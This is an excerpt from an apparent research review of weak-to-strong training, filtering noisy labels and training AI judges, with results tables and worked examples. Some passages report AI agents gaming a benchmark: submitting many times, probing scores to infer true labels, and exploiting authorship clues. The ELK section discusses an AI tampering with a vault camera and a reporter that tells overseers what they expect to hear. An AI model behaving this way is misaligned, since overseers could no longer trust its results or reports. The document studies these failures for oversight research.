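| Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 35.9% | 44.1% | 43.6% | 39.9% |

Easier puzzles alone helped the two smaller students but not the two larger ones, so the filter's benefit for the larger students must come from something else, most obviously its cleaner labels.

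Relabelling changed only 4.7% of the labels, and accuracy fell slightly in all four cases. Some of the teacher's "wrong" moves were good. The engine often rated them above the official solution, and about two-thirds led to a winning mate. A filter trained to predict agreement with an answer key can therefore keep a few answers that are better than the key's.

When both sets of puzzles had true labels, two students did better with the predictor's puzzles than with random ones, and the other two did slightly worse. Differences of a point or two are weak evidence here. In another test, doubling the training data from 25,000 to 50,000 puzzles lowered the score of Qwen3-1.7B trained on filtered data from 27.4% to 25.4%, and that of Qwen3-4B trained on true labels from 38.7% to 36.3%. Chance differences between training runs may therefore be as large as many of the effects in the table, and the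 significance tests account only for chance in which test puzzles were chosen.

Qwen3-14B reached 38.1% after training on unfiltered labels, nearly as high as with true labels. This is surprising because the teacher solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles, so roughly 93% of its labels must have been wrong. All the students scored 0% before training, and base models often failed to write a valid move. Even a bad move shows the student what format to use, and the student can then use its own knowledge of chess to find better ones. Raising the share of correct labels from about 7% to 95% added six more points.

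The filter failed to close the gap for the larger OLMo2 students. Their teacher, OLMo2-1B, was much better at chess, with 28.5%.

| Student | Unfiltered | Predictor | True labels | PGR with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 37.0% | 41.2% | 52.9% | 52% |
| OLMo2-13B | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% | 50% |

Purity was 93%, almost as high as with the Qwen3 teacher, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain a shortfall of 13 points. Perhaps these students had more to learn from puzzles that their teacher could not solve. Expansion theory would predict this if such puzzles had few correctly labelled neighbours, though nobody measured that. The comparison also makes the Qwen3 results less impressive. The filter matched true labels there, but with the same number of true labels, Qwen3-14B reached only 39.9%, while OLMo2-13B reached 54.5%.

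Uzunoğlu and colleagues also trained a chain of models from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B, each teaching the next larger one. With filtering, the 14B model reached 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when it was trained directly on the smallest model's filtered labels and 39.1% in a chain without filtering. Burns and colleagues had tried unfiltered chains, which improved results clearly on chess, slightly on the language tasks and not at all on the reward-model task.

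Each new teacher in the filtered chain needs its own predictor, because the predictor reads that teacher's activations. The chain thus gets new information from true labels at every step, unlike a model that retrains on its own majority vote. In tests on chess, the predictor ranked a right answer above a wrong one 76% of the time after training on 100 labelled puzzles, 84% after 1,000 and 96% after 50,000. Anyone with 50,000 labelled puzzles could train the student on them directly, so the method saves labels only if the predictor also works on datasets other than the one that supplied its labels.

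### Whether any reward would have raised the mathematics scores

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested that kind of transfer in mathematics. They trained the predictor on MATH and used it to select a teacher's answers to harder problems from Omni-MATH. They then trained students by reinforcement learning, using the selected answers as the answer key, and tested them on AIME competition problems from 1983 to 2024.

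The selection favoured easy problems even more than the filters of Shi and colleagues did. With Qwen3-1.7B as the teacher, the easiest level made up 12% of the pool but 57% of the 416 problems kept. The two hardest levels made up 67% of the pool but 12% of the kept problems. Only about ten of these 51 problems had a correct label, compared with 69% of all the problems kept.

| Teacher and student | Untrained | Unfiltered | Predictor | True labels |
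|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 27.2% | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 26.8% | 27.4% | 28.4% |

The students improved greatly even though almost a third of the selected labels were wrong. Wrong labels may do little harm in reinforcement learning, because a problem doesn't change the student if none of its responses match the label. But training on unfiltered labels also produced most of the gain, so it is unclear whether the labels mattered much.

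Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, had given good reason to ask. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with several rewards, some meaningless, and measured how much its accuracy on MATH-500 changed from the initial 49.4%.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 points |
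| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| Nothing in particular (half of all responses, at random) | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 points |

Most other models did not respond this way. Meaningless rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo2 models and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues also tried test-time reinforcement learning, the majority-vote method of Zuo and colleagues, on ten models. It worked consistently on the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on the others. Shao and colleagues recommend testing any new reward on several model families.

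One explanation is that training brings out a habit the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, which it can't run. It answered 60.9% of questions correctly when it used code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with meaningless rewards raised the share of responses with code from 65% to over 90%. This can explain only part of the gain, because if both accuracies had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have added about 8 points rather than the observed 21.

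In the February 2026 revision of their study, Shao and colleagues explain that a random reward can push a model in a consistent direction because of clipping, a safeguard in the training algorithm. The algorithm stops raising a token's probability once it exceeds 1 + *ε* times its earlier value, and stops lowering it below 1 − *ε* times that value. If *ε* is 0.2 and a token has a probability of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, but the lower limit of 0.72 still applies. Clipping therefore restrains random decreases more than random increases, and the model becomes more inclined to do what it already favoured.

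Memorised answers may also explain these gains. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and rewards based on true answers raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions postdate the models' training data, rewards not based on true answers changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training on such rewards activates shortcuts to memorised answers, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to contaminated test data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that it describes as free of this problem. It concludes that, under random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the model's output is and teaches the model nothing about correct answers.

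All the students in the mathematics table are Qwen models, the AIME problems are mostly old, and no student was trained with random rewards for comparison. Some of the rise from 18.9% to about 27% may therefore have nothing to do with the labels. These factors are less likely to explain the predictor's advantage over unfiltered labels, but that advantage was less than one point for the three 8B students.

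A further experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues is more convincing. They trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on labels from Gemma3-1B. The Llama family is much less sensitive to meaningless rewards. They trained the predictor on GSM8K and kept the 500 problems it ranked highest out of about 7,500 from MATH.

| Training data for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 45.8% |
| Unfiltered weak labels | 43.0% |
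| Labels to which the teacher gave a high probability | 41.3% |
| Labels for which the teacher reported high confidence | 44.2% |
| Labels chosen by the predictor | 51.1% |
| True labels | 51.7% |

The choice of labels clearly mattered here, since the other three weakly trained students did worse than before training. The evidence comes from only one pair of models and 500 test problems.

### Selection methods found by AI agents

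The *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* study by Wen and colleagues is closer to training a supervisor. The student, Qwen3-4B-Base, learned from the much smaller Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The hand-tuned methods were training on all weak labels, training only on confident ones, drawing out the student's own judgement without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the teacher. None of them exceeded a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23.

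Other work has had more success with a confidence filter. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* reports substantially better results from training only on the preference labels in which a weak model was highly confident. How well this works presumably depends on how often the weak model is confidently wrong.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 raised the PGR to 0.97, working for a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Wen and colleagues describe several of the agents' methods, most of which select or reweight examples.

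| Method | PGR | Treatment of the weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 0.93 | Uses an example more often if a signal in the student's activations agrees with its label |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | Keeps every example but replaces its label with an estimate based on both models |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Keeps the half whose labels best fit the student's representation of the examples |
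| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Trains on the teacher's more confident half, then on everything |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Keeps every example but softens the labels from which the student learns least |

The first method begins with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks in the student's activations for a direction that reverses when the two replies swap places. CCS doesn't determine which end of the direction means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. It then trains the student briefly on the reweighted examples. Next, without using labels, it adjusts the student to give confident verdicts that stay the same when the replies change order. The final verdict combines 16 students. Because the method has so many parts, we can't tell from its score of 0.93 how much the selection contributed.

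The checks in these methods can also miss systematic errors. A student that always prefers the longer reply passes a consistency check that changes the order of the replies. Overlap density favours examples whose neighbours have the same label, which should remove scattered errors but would not catch a teacher that is wrong about a whole group of similar examples.

The MDL curriculum suggests that a filter can be temporary. It starts with the labels a confidence filter would keep, then adds the rest at half the learning rate. It scored about three times as high as the best hand-tuned method, which might mean that the less confident examples are useful once the student has learned the basic pattern.

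All these scores are probably too high. The agents could submit predictions for the test set as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, so the test set also guided the search. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others changed one prediction at a time to infer the true label from the change in score. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

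Results on new tasks are more informative. The researchers applied the agents' best method to judging solutions in mathematics and code, changing only its settings, and it reached PGRs of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It depended heavily on the judgements the student could make without training, which were much weaker for code.

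The researchers tried only one method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4, and it gained just half a percentage point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the full study identifies it as the EM posterior, with a PGR of 0.78. The EM posterior uses the student's own preferences to correct the teacher's labels, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of eliciting them would help. Because the EM posterior discards no examples, the trial provides little evidence about filters as such.

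### Replacing weak labels with the student's own answers

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train a classifier to find the questions the student can already answer, because a developer who could identify those questions would not need the teacher for them.

1. Ask the student questions with known answers, and record which it gets right.
2. Train it to predict, from the question alone, whether it will be right.
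3. On the new dataset, use the student's own answer as the label if the predicted probability is above 80%.
4. Otherwise use the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

The adjusted label is 90% the original weak label and 10% an average over the other questions in the batch, weighted towards the most similar ones. Unlike an agreement filter, this method can keep a question that only the student gets right, with the right label, as long as the classifier identifies it as one the student can answer.

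They tested it on three of the language datasets that Burns and colleagues used, in the same yes-or-no format. The student was Qwen-14B, and they trained the classifier on ARC with its true answers.

| Teacher and dataset | Teacher | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective method | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
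| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

The selective method did best in every row, but its PGR ranged from 71% on SciQ with the stronger teacher to 15% on BoolQ with GPT-2.

Much of the gain may come from the additional true labels rather than from choosing between the two models' answers. In a control experiment, Lang, Huang and Li trained the classifier alongside the student but still used the teacher's label for every question. With Qwen-1.8B as the teacher, this raised PGR on SciQ from 45% to 64%, compared with 71% for the full method. It produced about two-thirds of the full method's improvement on BoolQ and about a third on CosmosQA.

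The method also depends on how well the classifier predicts which questions the student can answer. If it wrongly predicts that the student can answer a question, the student trains on its own mistake instead of the teacher's label, which might have been right. After training on ARC, the classifier ranked a question the student could answer above one it could not 89% of the time on SciQ, 79% on BoolQ, and 64% on Winogrande, a test of common sense. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, it did so 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, although a classifier trained on GSM8K reached 69%.

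Uzunoğlu and colleagues' predictor likewise lost nearly all its value when they moved it from chess to multiple-choice questions. For work that nobody can grade, the true labels would have to come from easier work, and these tests give little reason to expect that a predictor trained on those labels would still recognise errors in the harder work.

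## Training judges: does the model learn the truth or the teacher's opinion?

Many judges write an assessment of the responses before giving a verdict. Preference data usually contain only verdicts, so developers have the judge write its own assessments and keep those that end in the labelled verdict. This is the STaR loop applied to judging, but the labels are less reliable than the answers to arithmetic problems, because a label on a pair of responses may only be somebody's opinion.

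### Keeping assessments whose verdict matches the label

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained a judge as follows.

1. Take an instruction and two responses, with a label for which response is better.
2. Have a judge write 15 assessments of the pair, each ending in a verdict.
3. Delete the assessments whose verdict differs from the label, and keep one of the others at random. If none is left, drop the pair.
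4. Balance the data so that "A is better" and "B is better" are equally common.
5. Fine-tune the original model on the kept assessments, and use the result as the judge in the next round.

Llama 3 70B scored 75.4% on RewardBench, a common test of judges, before training and 88.3% after five rounds. The researchers labeled each training pair by how they had built it, without human annotation. Similar training on 10,000 human annotations gave 85.6%. About two-thirds of the gain came in the first round, when a different model, Mixtral, wrote the assessments, so some of the gain may come from imitating Mixtral.

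Training a model only on the assessments that match the labels does not always help. In *Generative Reward Models*, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the labels on 67.75% of test pairs before this training and 67.4% afterwards. Training that also made the mismatched assessments less likely raised agreement to 73.9%, about the same as a conventional reward model.

However, GPT-4 supplied those labels for the UltraFeedback dataset, so higher agreement could mean better judgement or better imitation of GPT-4. Across its experiments, *Generative Reward Models* reports gains over untrained judges of 9% to 31% on the kind of data used for training and 2% to 6% on other data. This pattern could have arisen because the judges partly learned the labeller's preferences, or just because they had practised on similar questions.

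Since 2025, developers have increasingly trained judges by reinforcement learning. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an assessment a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. Because judges often favour whichever response comes first, they also show each pair in both orders and give a further reward only if both verdicts are right. *ConsistRM* (2026) describes related judges, including RM-R1, which first imitates high-quality reasoning and then learns from checked verdicts, and Reward Reasoning Models, which need no example reasoning. It notes that such judges still depend on good labels or reasoning from elsewhere, and instead trains a judge on its own consistency. This removes the need for a labeller but again risks strengthening consistent errors.

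### A correct critique with the "wrong" verdict

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the average of a list of numbers. Response A is tidy and well commented, but it crashes if the list is empty. Response B is plainer but handles an empty list correctly. A hurried reviewer misses the crash and prefers A.

The judge writes 15 assessments. Four point out the crash and choose B, while 11 praise the comments and choose A. The filter deletes the four and keeps one of the 11, so the judge trains on an assessment that overlooks the crash. If all 15 had found the crash and chosen B, the filter would have discarded the pair. With STaR's hints, the judge would instead have had to argue for A, the response that crashes.

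An assessment could also mention the crash, call it minor and choose A. The filter would accept it, and the judge would learn to notice such bugs and dismiss them.

Learning from failures helped in *Generative Reward Models*, but methods that do so cause more damage when the label is wrong, as it is here. In reinforcement learning, the average reward for the 15 assessments is 0.73, so the four correct critiques score below average and training makes them less likely. One careless label has little effect, but if reviewers regularly miss crashes on unusual inputs, the judge learns that pointing out those crashes leads to a verdict that is marked wrong.

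### Labels known by construction

A developer can create the flaw themselves to get a correct label without relying on a reviewer. For example, they can take a working function, delete the line that handles empty lists, and ask the judge which version is better. The label is right even if most reviewers would miss the difference, so the filter now keeps the critiques that find the resulting crash.

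Wang, Kulikov and colleagues used the same principle with a different kind of flaw. They had a language model slightly alter an instruction and then answer the altered version well. That answer served as the bad response to the original instruction. Whitehouse and colleagues trained on 17,000 pairs of this kind and 5,000 pairs of math solutions in which the worse solution had the wrong final answer.

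The table shows their judges' accuracy before and after training. PPE is a collection of tests in which some labels come from people's preferences and others from checks of correctness. JudgeBench has difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and FollowBenchEval tests whether a response meets detailed requirements. On these last two, a judgment counts as correct only if the judge picks the better response whichever of the two is shown first.

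| Test | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preferences | 56.4% → 60.3% | 65.9% → 66.3% |
| PPE, correctness | 54.7% → 59.2% | 65.7% → 72.9% |
| JudgeBench | 32.3% → 42.0% | 48.6% → 60.0% |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2% → 48.3% | 52.2% → 69.3% |

The larger judge became much better at recognising correct responses, but its agreement with people hardly changed. Similarly, the judge from Wang, Kulikov and colleagues gained 13 points on RewardBench, but its agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. These results suggest that constructed labels can teach something other than human opinion. However, the smaller judge in the table improved by similar amounts on both parts of PPE.

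A judge trained on constructed flaws may also learn something narrower than the truth. On RewardBench, the largest gain was in the Chat Hard category, where accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2%. Some Chat Hard pairs come from LLMBar, a test that, like the training data, builds bad responses from altered instructions. On reasoning questions, accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 81.0%, while training on human annotations gave 86.7%.

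Constructed labels can also be wrong, since a response to the altered instruction sometimes suits the original instruction better than the response written for it. The examples can also contain clues to the label that are unrelated to quality. In Wen and colleagues' experiments with AI agents, the coding data contained solutions from several models. One agent worked out which solutions came from the same model and which model was more often right, then used this to predict the labels without checking the code. A judge could similarly learn to recognise inserted bugs by the style of whoever inserted them.

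### Two rules that fit the same labels

A judge trained on a reviewer's verdicts could learn to report which response is better, or to predict which one the reviewer would choose. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why training may not separate the two, using the example of an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video still looks good.

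To predict that video correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a "reporter", an added component that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can label only the cases they understand, so the reporter trains on those and has to generalise to the rest.

Two different reporters could do well in this training. A direct translator converts what the system represents into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan. Both give identical answers throughout training if the labelers never make a mistake, but if the labelers do, the human simulator fits the data better because it predicts the mistake.

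For a judge, the corresponding rules are "report the truth" and "predict the teacher". Suppose there are two possible verdicts, and random noise flips 5% of the labels under either rule. An ideal learner compares how well the rules predict each kept label.

| Kept example | Probability under "report the truth" | Probability under "predict the teacher" | Odds for "predict the teacher" |
|---|---|---|---|
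| Teacher right | 95% | 95% | 1 to 1 |
| Teacher wrong | 5% | 95% | 19 to 1 |

Examples the teacher gets right don't change the odds, however many there are. Each teacher error that is kept multiplies the odds of "predict the teacher" by 19, so three errors favour it by 19³, or about 6,900 to 1.

More generally, if noise changes a share *ε* of labels and spreads them evenly over the wrong options, each kept error multiplies the odds by

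(1 − *ε*)(*K* − 1) / *ε*

where *K* is the number of options. With 20% noise and two options, the factor is only 4. With 5% noise and five options, it is 76. Having more options therefore reduces the number of errors that an agreement filter keeps, but makes each of those errors stronger evidence for imitation.

A perfect filter removes this evidence, so whether the student learns the truth or the teacher's opinion depends on its prior, meaning its initial beliefs. The filtered data also contains no evidence favoring the truth over the teacher's opinion, because that would require a correct label on an example the teacher gets wrong, and every label is the teacher's.

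A constructed label can supply the missing evidence. If the teacher would have overlooked the deleted line in the averaging function, the correct label favours the truth by 19 to 1 and cancels out one kept error. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar remedy, in which a person tampers with the vault's camera in a way that would fool other people and then labels the case. They conclude that this isn't enough in the worst case, because the reporter could learn to simulate a person who checks for every trick a human could devise. It would then answer all the constructed cases correctly but miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands.

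A judge that matched an exceptionally careful reviewer would still be very useful for most code today. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work however capable the AI becomes, so a single plausible failure is enough for them to reject a method. They say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and they don't claim it would usually be a human simulator.

### How well the premises hold

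Real filters keep some errors, and an ideal learner responds to the number of errors rather than their share. A filter with 98% purity leaves 20 wrong labels among 1,000. If "predict the teacher" predicts all 20, those labels favour it over "predict the truth" by more than 10²⁵ to 1, and a larger dataset with the same purity favours it even more. Raising purity from 90% to 98% would then have no practical effect on which rule the learner adopts.

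The odds of 19 to 1 also assume that the student can predict the teacher's errors. If a reviewer sometimes clicks the wrong button, no rule can predict when, and the errors favour neither side.

Many errors fall in between. Suppose the student can tell only that the teacher gets one kind of question wrong 30% of the time. "Predict the teacher" then gives a correct label a probability of 68% and a wrong one 32%, while "report the truth" still gives 95% and 5%. Ten such questions with three errors favour "predict the teacher" by about 25 to 1. If a perfect filter removes the three errors, the remaining seven favour "report the truth" by about 10 to 1, because the labels are now more accurate than expected from a teacher with a 30% error rate.

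When the teacher's errors are partly unpredictable, filtered data can therefore favour learning the truth over learning the teacher's opinion. But the evidence is weak, since another rule, such as "predict what the teacher says when it is sure", might fit the same labels. The data also provides no evidence in the teacher's blind spots, because a perfect filter leaves no labels there.

Burns and colleagues tested how much the predictability of a teacher's errors matters. In one experiment, the student was a simple classifier that read a language model's activations on science questions, and the teacher could use only some of the same features. The student could therefore reproduce the teacher's answers, and it was hardly any more accurate than the teacher. When the researchers replaced the teacher's errors with the same number of random ones, the student was much more accurate than its labels.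 In another test, the researchers put the errors on the longest questions, and language models learned to copy those errors sooner than they learned to copy a weak model's natural errors.

In their most extreme test, they wrote the weak label into the question. Each prompt ended with the speaker saying they thought the answer was correct or incorrect, then asking for the model's view. This made copying the teacher trivial, so the average share of the performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

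Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people think and say, so human labels may be closer to this extreme than a small model's labels are. Mistakes that most reviewers make would still be easier to predict than one reviewer's lapses of attention, and an agreement filter is more likely to keep the common mistakes.

### What the student favours before training

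If filtered labels can't decide between the rules, developers might try to make training favour the truth. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* examine proposals to do this for the vault's reporter. One would reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more on the system's internal state, since a human simulator may give the same reassuring answer each time. But a reporter could use that internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among explanations a person would find plausible. If simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating honestly, this strategy is too.

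*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) is more optimistic about the student's prior. It studies methods that choose the set of answers that a pretrained model gives the highest joint probability. It argues that a pretrained model is the best practical prior because it comes closest to the process that produced the data. This is a good reason to trust the model on tasks where people's writing is mostly accurate. But people's writing also contains common misconceptions, and a model that predicts text well has to represent those too.

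### Tests where the truth and the teacher disagree

To find out whether a student model has learned the truth or its teacher's opinion, researchers can train it on examples where the two agree and test it on examples where they differ. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built models for this purpose in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, the error was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

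The researchers then trained probes on the models' internal activations, using only prompts with Alice from the easiest quarter of the questions. In those prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to read either. The researchers tested the probes on the hardest quarter, in prompts with Bob.

The best type of probe ranked a random true statement above a random false one 79% of the time. Probes trained on Bob's answers did so 53% of the time, and probes trained on true labels with Alice did so 87% of the time. The best probe therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between those two results, even though the model was giving wrong answers and the questions were harder than any the probe was trained on.

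Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer that worked nearly as well as the best one on Alice's easy questions, which requires no labels from Bob's prompts. A developer who picked the most accurate layer instead could get a probe that repeats the model's errors.

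Recovery also varied between tasks. It was 92% for deciding whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere but 40% for the SciQ science questions. When the researchers varied the wording of the questions for one model, recovery by the best type of probe fell only from 87% to 83%, but recovery by contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, fell from 67% to −1%. The researchers also created the errors by lightly fine-tuning models that could already answer many of the questions, which may have left the correct answers unusually easy to recover. When they changed all the weights instead of training a small adapter, the best probe's average recovery fell from 76% to 69%.

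They had more success detecting that something was wrong. A detector fitted only to Alice's easy questions learned what the probes' readings normally look like. When it compared one of Bob's hard questions with one of Alice's, it ranked Bob's as more unusual 95% of the time on average.

### Removing the teacher

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without a teacher, so the student's prior had to supply the answer. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. It gives a set of labels the score

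*U* = *α* · Σᵢ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where *P* is the pretrained model's probability for label *y*ᵢ on example *x*ᵢ, and *α* sets the balance between the two parts.

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and let the model choose its label, with the labelled examples in the prompt.
3. Resolve contradictions, such as two different answers to one question that are both marked correct.
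4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, relabelling earlier examples where necessary, and then fine-tune the model on the result.

The table compares the method with training on other labels. In the last task, the model had to tell which of two blog posts had a male author.

| Task | Coherent labels | True labels | Human labels |
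|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | – |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | – |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | – | 65.5% |
| Identifying the author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

TruthfulQA is the most relevant result because its questions have popular wrong answers, so a model that had learned to predict what people believe should do badly on them. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model did nearly as well as one trained on true labels, so the concept most coherent to it must have been close to the truth. An 8-billion-parameter model fell somewhat further short. The test is old and public, so its answers may have been in the models' pretraining data, which the researchers could not check.

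Alpaca is the task closest to training a supervisor, but its result is less relevant. Each training label came from one person, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four people. The unsupervised judge predicted the group's opinion better than a judge trained on individual opinions did. This doesn't show that it could correct the group. The blog posts are a clearer case of surpassing human labels, since people got only about 60% of the test pairs right.

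The method's own errors also did less harm than random ones. Wen, Ankner and colleagues randomly flipped enough true labels to match the accuracy of the coherent labels, and models prompted with the coherent labels did substantially better than models prompted with the flipped set. The researchers suspect that the coherent labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, most of the remaining errors are ones the model would have made anyway.

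They also trained a reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 pairs without human labels, and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with a reward model based on human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. However, these scores came from another reward model, so the comparison can't show whether either assistant had learned to exploit errors that all the reward models share.

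The method fails if the model would not favour the intended concept by itself. The researchers invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The model did no better than guessing. Such an arbitrary taste is an extreme example, but a developer could have the same difficulty with any standard that differs from what the model would call "better".

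### When something is more prominent than the truth

Canavan and colleagues looked for such failures in 2026 by adding misleading features to the data. The damage depended on how prominent the feature was. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and changing the tense usually changed it by less than two. Both did less harm than a character's endorsement of one solution. Even though the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, the predictions from all but one of the methods matched toxicity about as closely as they matched sexual explicitness, or more closely.

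Uneven data also caused problems. Methods trained without labels were poor at recognising malicious computer commands when 99% or all of their training examples were safe. None ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. The probe trained on number comparisons avoided this problem because it never used the uneven data. Agreement filters can produce similarly uneven data. If reviewers rarely spot bugs, most of the code they and the student agree on will be labelled "correct".

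Combining many probes helped in some tests, as did training on easy examples with true labels together with the unlabelled target data, but neither remedy was reliable. Canavan and colleagues tested only prompts and probes, not fine-tuned judges or weak-to-strong training. They also did not let the models reason before answering, so their results do not show that a judge that reasons at length would fail in the same way.

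A model trained only on correct labels for easy examples can still fail on hard ones. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. The models improved on chess puzzles overall, but on puzzles rated above 2000 they did about as well as before training or slightly worse. A judge can therefore fail on hard cases without having learned to imitate its teacher, and its wrong verdicts alone aren't enough to tell whether it learned the teacher's opinion or failed to generalize from easy cases. In chess, people can detect the failure by checking the official solutions. Canavan and colleagues warn that when a judge evaluates work people can't check, a failure may go unnoticed until it causes serious harm.

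## Using disagreements and measuring inherited errors

A developer needs a test that can distinguish a student that corrected its teacher's errors from one that copied them. The easiest test, scoring the student against held-out weak labels, often gives higher scores for copying.

### Scoring a student against weak labels

Suppose a teacher gets 80% of two-option questions right and its student gets 90%, with independent errors. Graded against the teacher's weak labels, the student scores 74%, because the two agree when both are right (72% of questions) or both are wrong (2%).

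| Student | True accuracy | Score against weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the teacher | 80% | 100% |
| Keeps every right answer, corrects half the errors | 90% | 90% |
| Errors independent of the teacher's | 90% | 74% |
| Always right | 100% | 80% |

With two options, every mismatch between student and label is either a correction or a new error. The score counts both as mistakes.

Wrong labels can reverse a ranking. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a much cheaper judge that returns only a verdict and its probabilities. Both had to decide whether supplied evidence supported an answer. By the benchmark's own labels, JEV made 30 errors on 240 answers and GPT-6 made 32. One of the researchers then judged the disputed answers again without seeing the labels or the models' verdicts. With the corrected labels, JEV had 10 errors and GPT-6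 had 4. The re-examined answers included 26 that both models had got wrong according to the original labels, and the evidence did not support 24 of those labels.

Using another model to mark the student's work has a similar weakness. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers without an answer key, and each gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own, even after accounting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

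### Checking a sample of disagreements

A better test uses trusted answers, but only where student and teacher disagree. When they give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the question adds nothing to the difference between their accuracies. That difference is

share of disagreements × (student right − teacher right, among disagreements)

If they disagree on 15% of questions, and the student is right in 60% of those cases and the teacher in 30%, the student is 0.15 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 4.5 percentage points more accurate. (Both are wrong in the other 10%, which requires more than two options.)

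Labelling only disagreements saves a lot of work. With trusted answers for 200 randomly chosen disagreements, the student's estimated 4.5-point advantage has a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 points. With 200 questions chosen from the whole set, only about 30 would be disagreements, and the margin would be about 5.1 points, too wide to show that the student is better.

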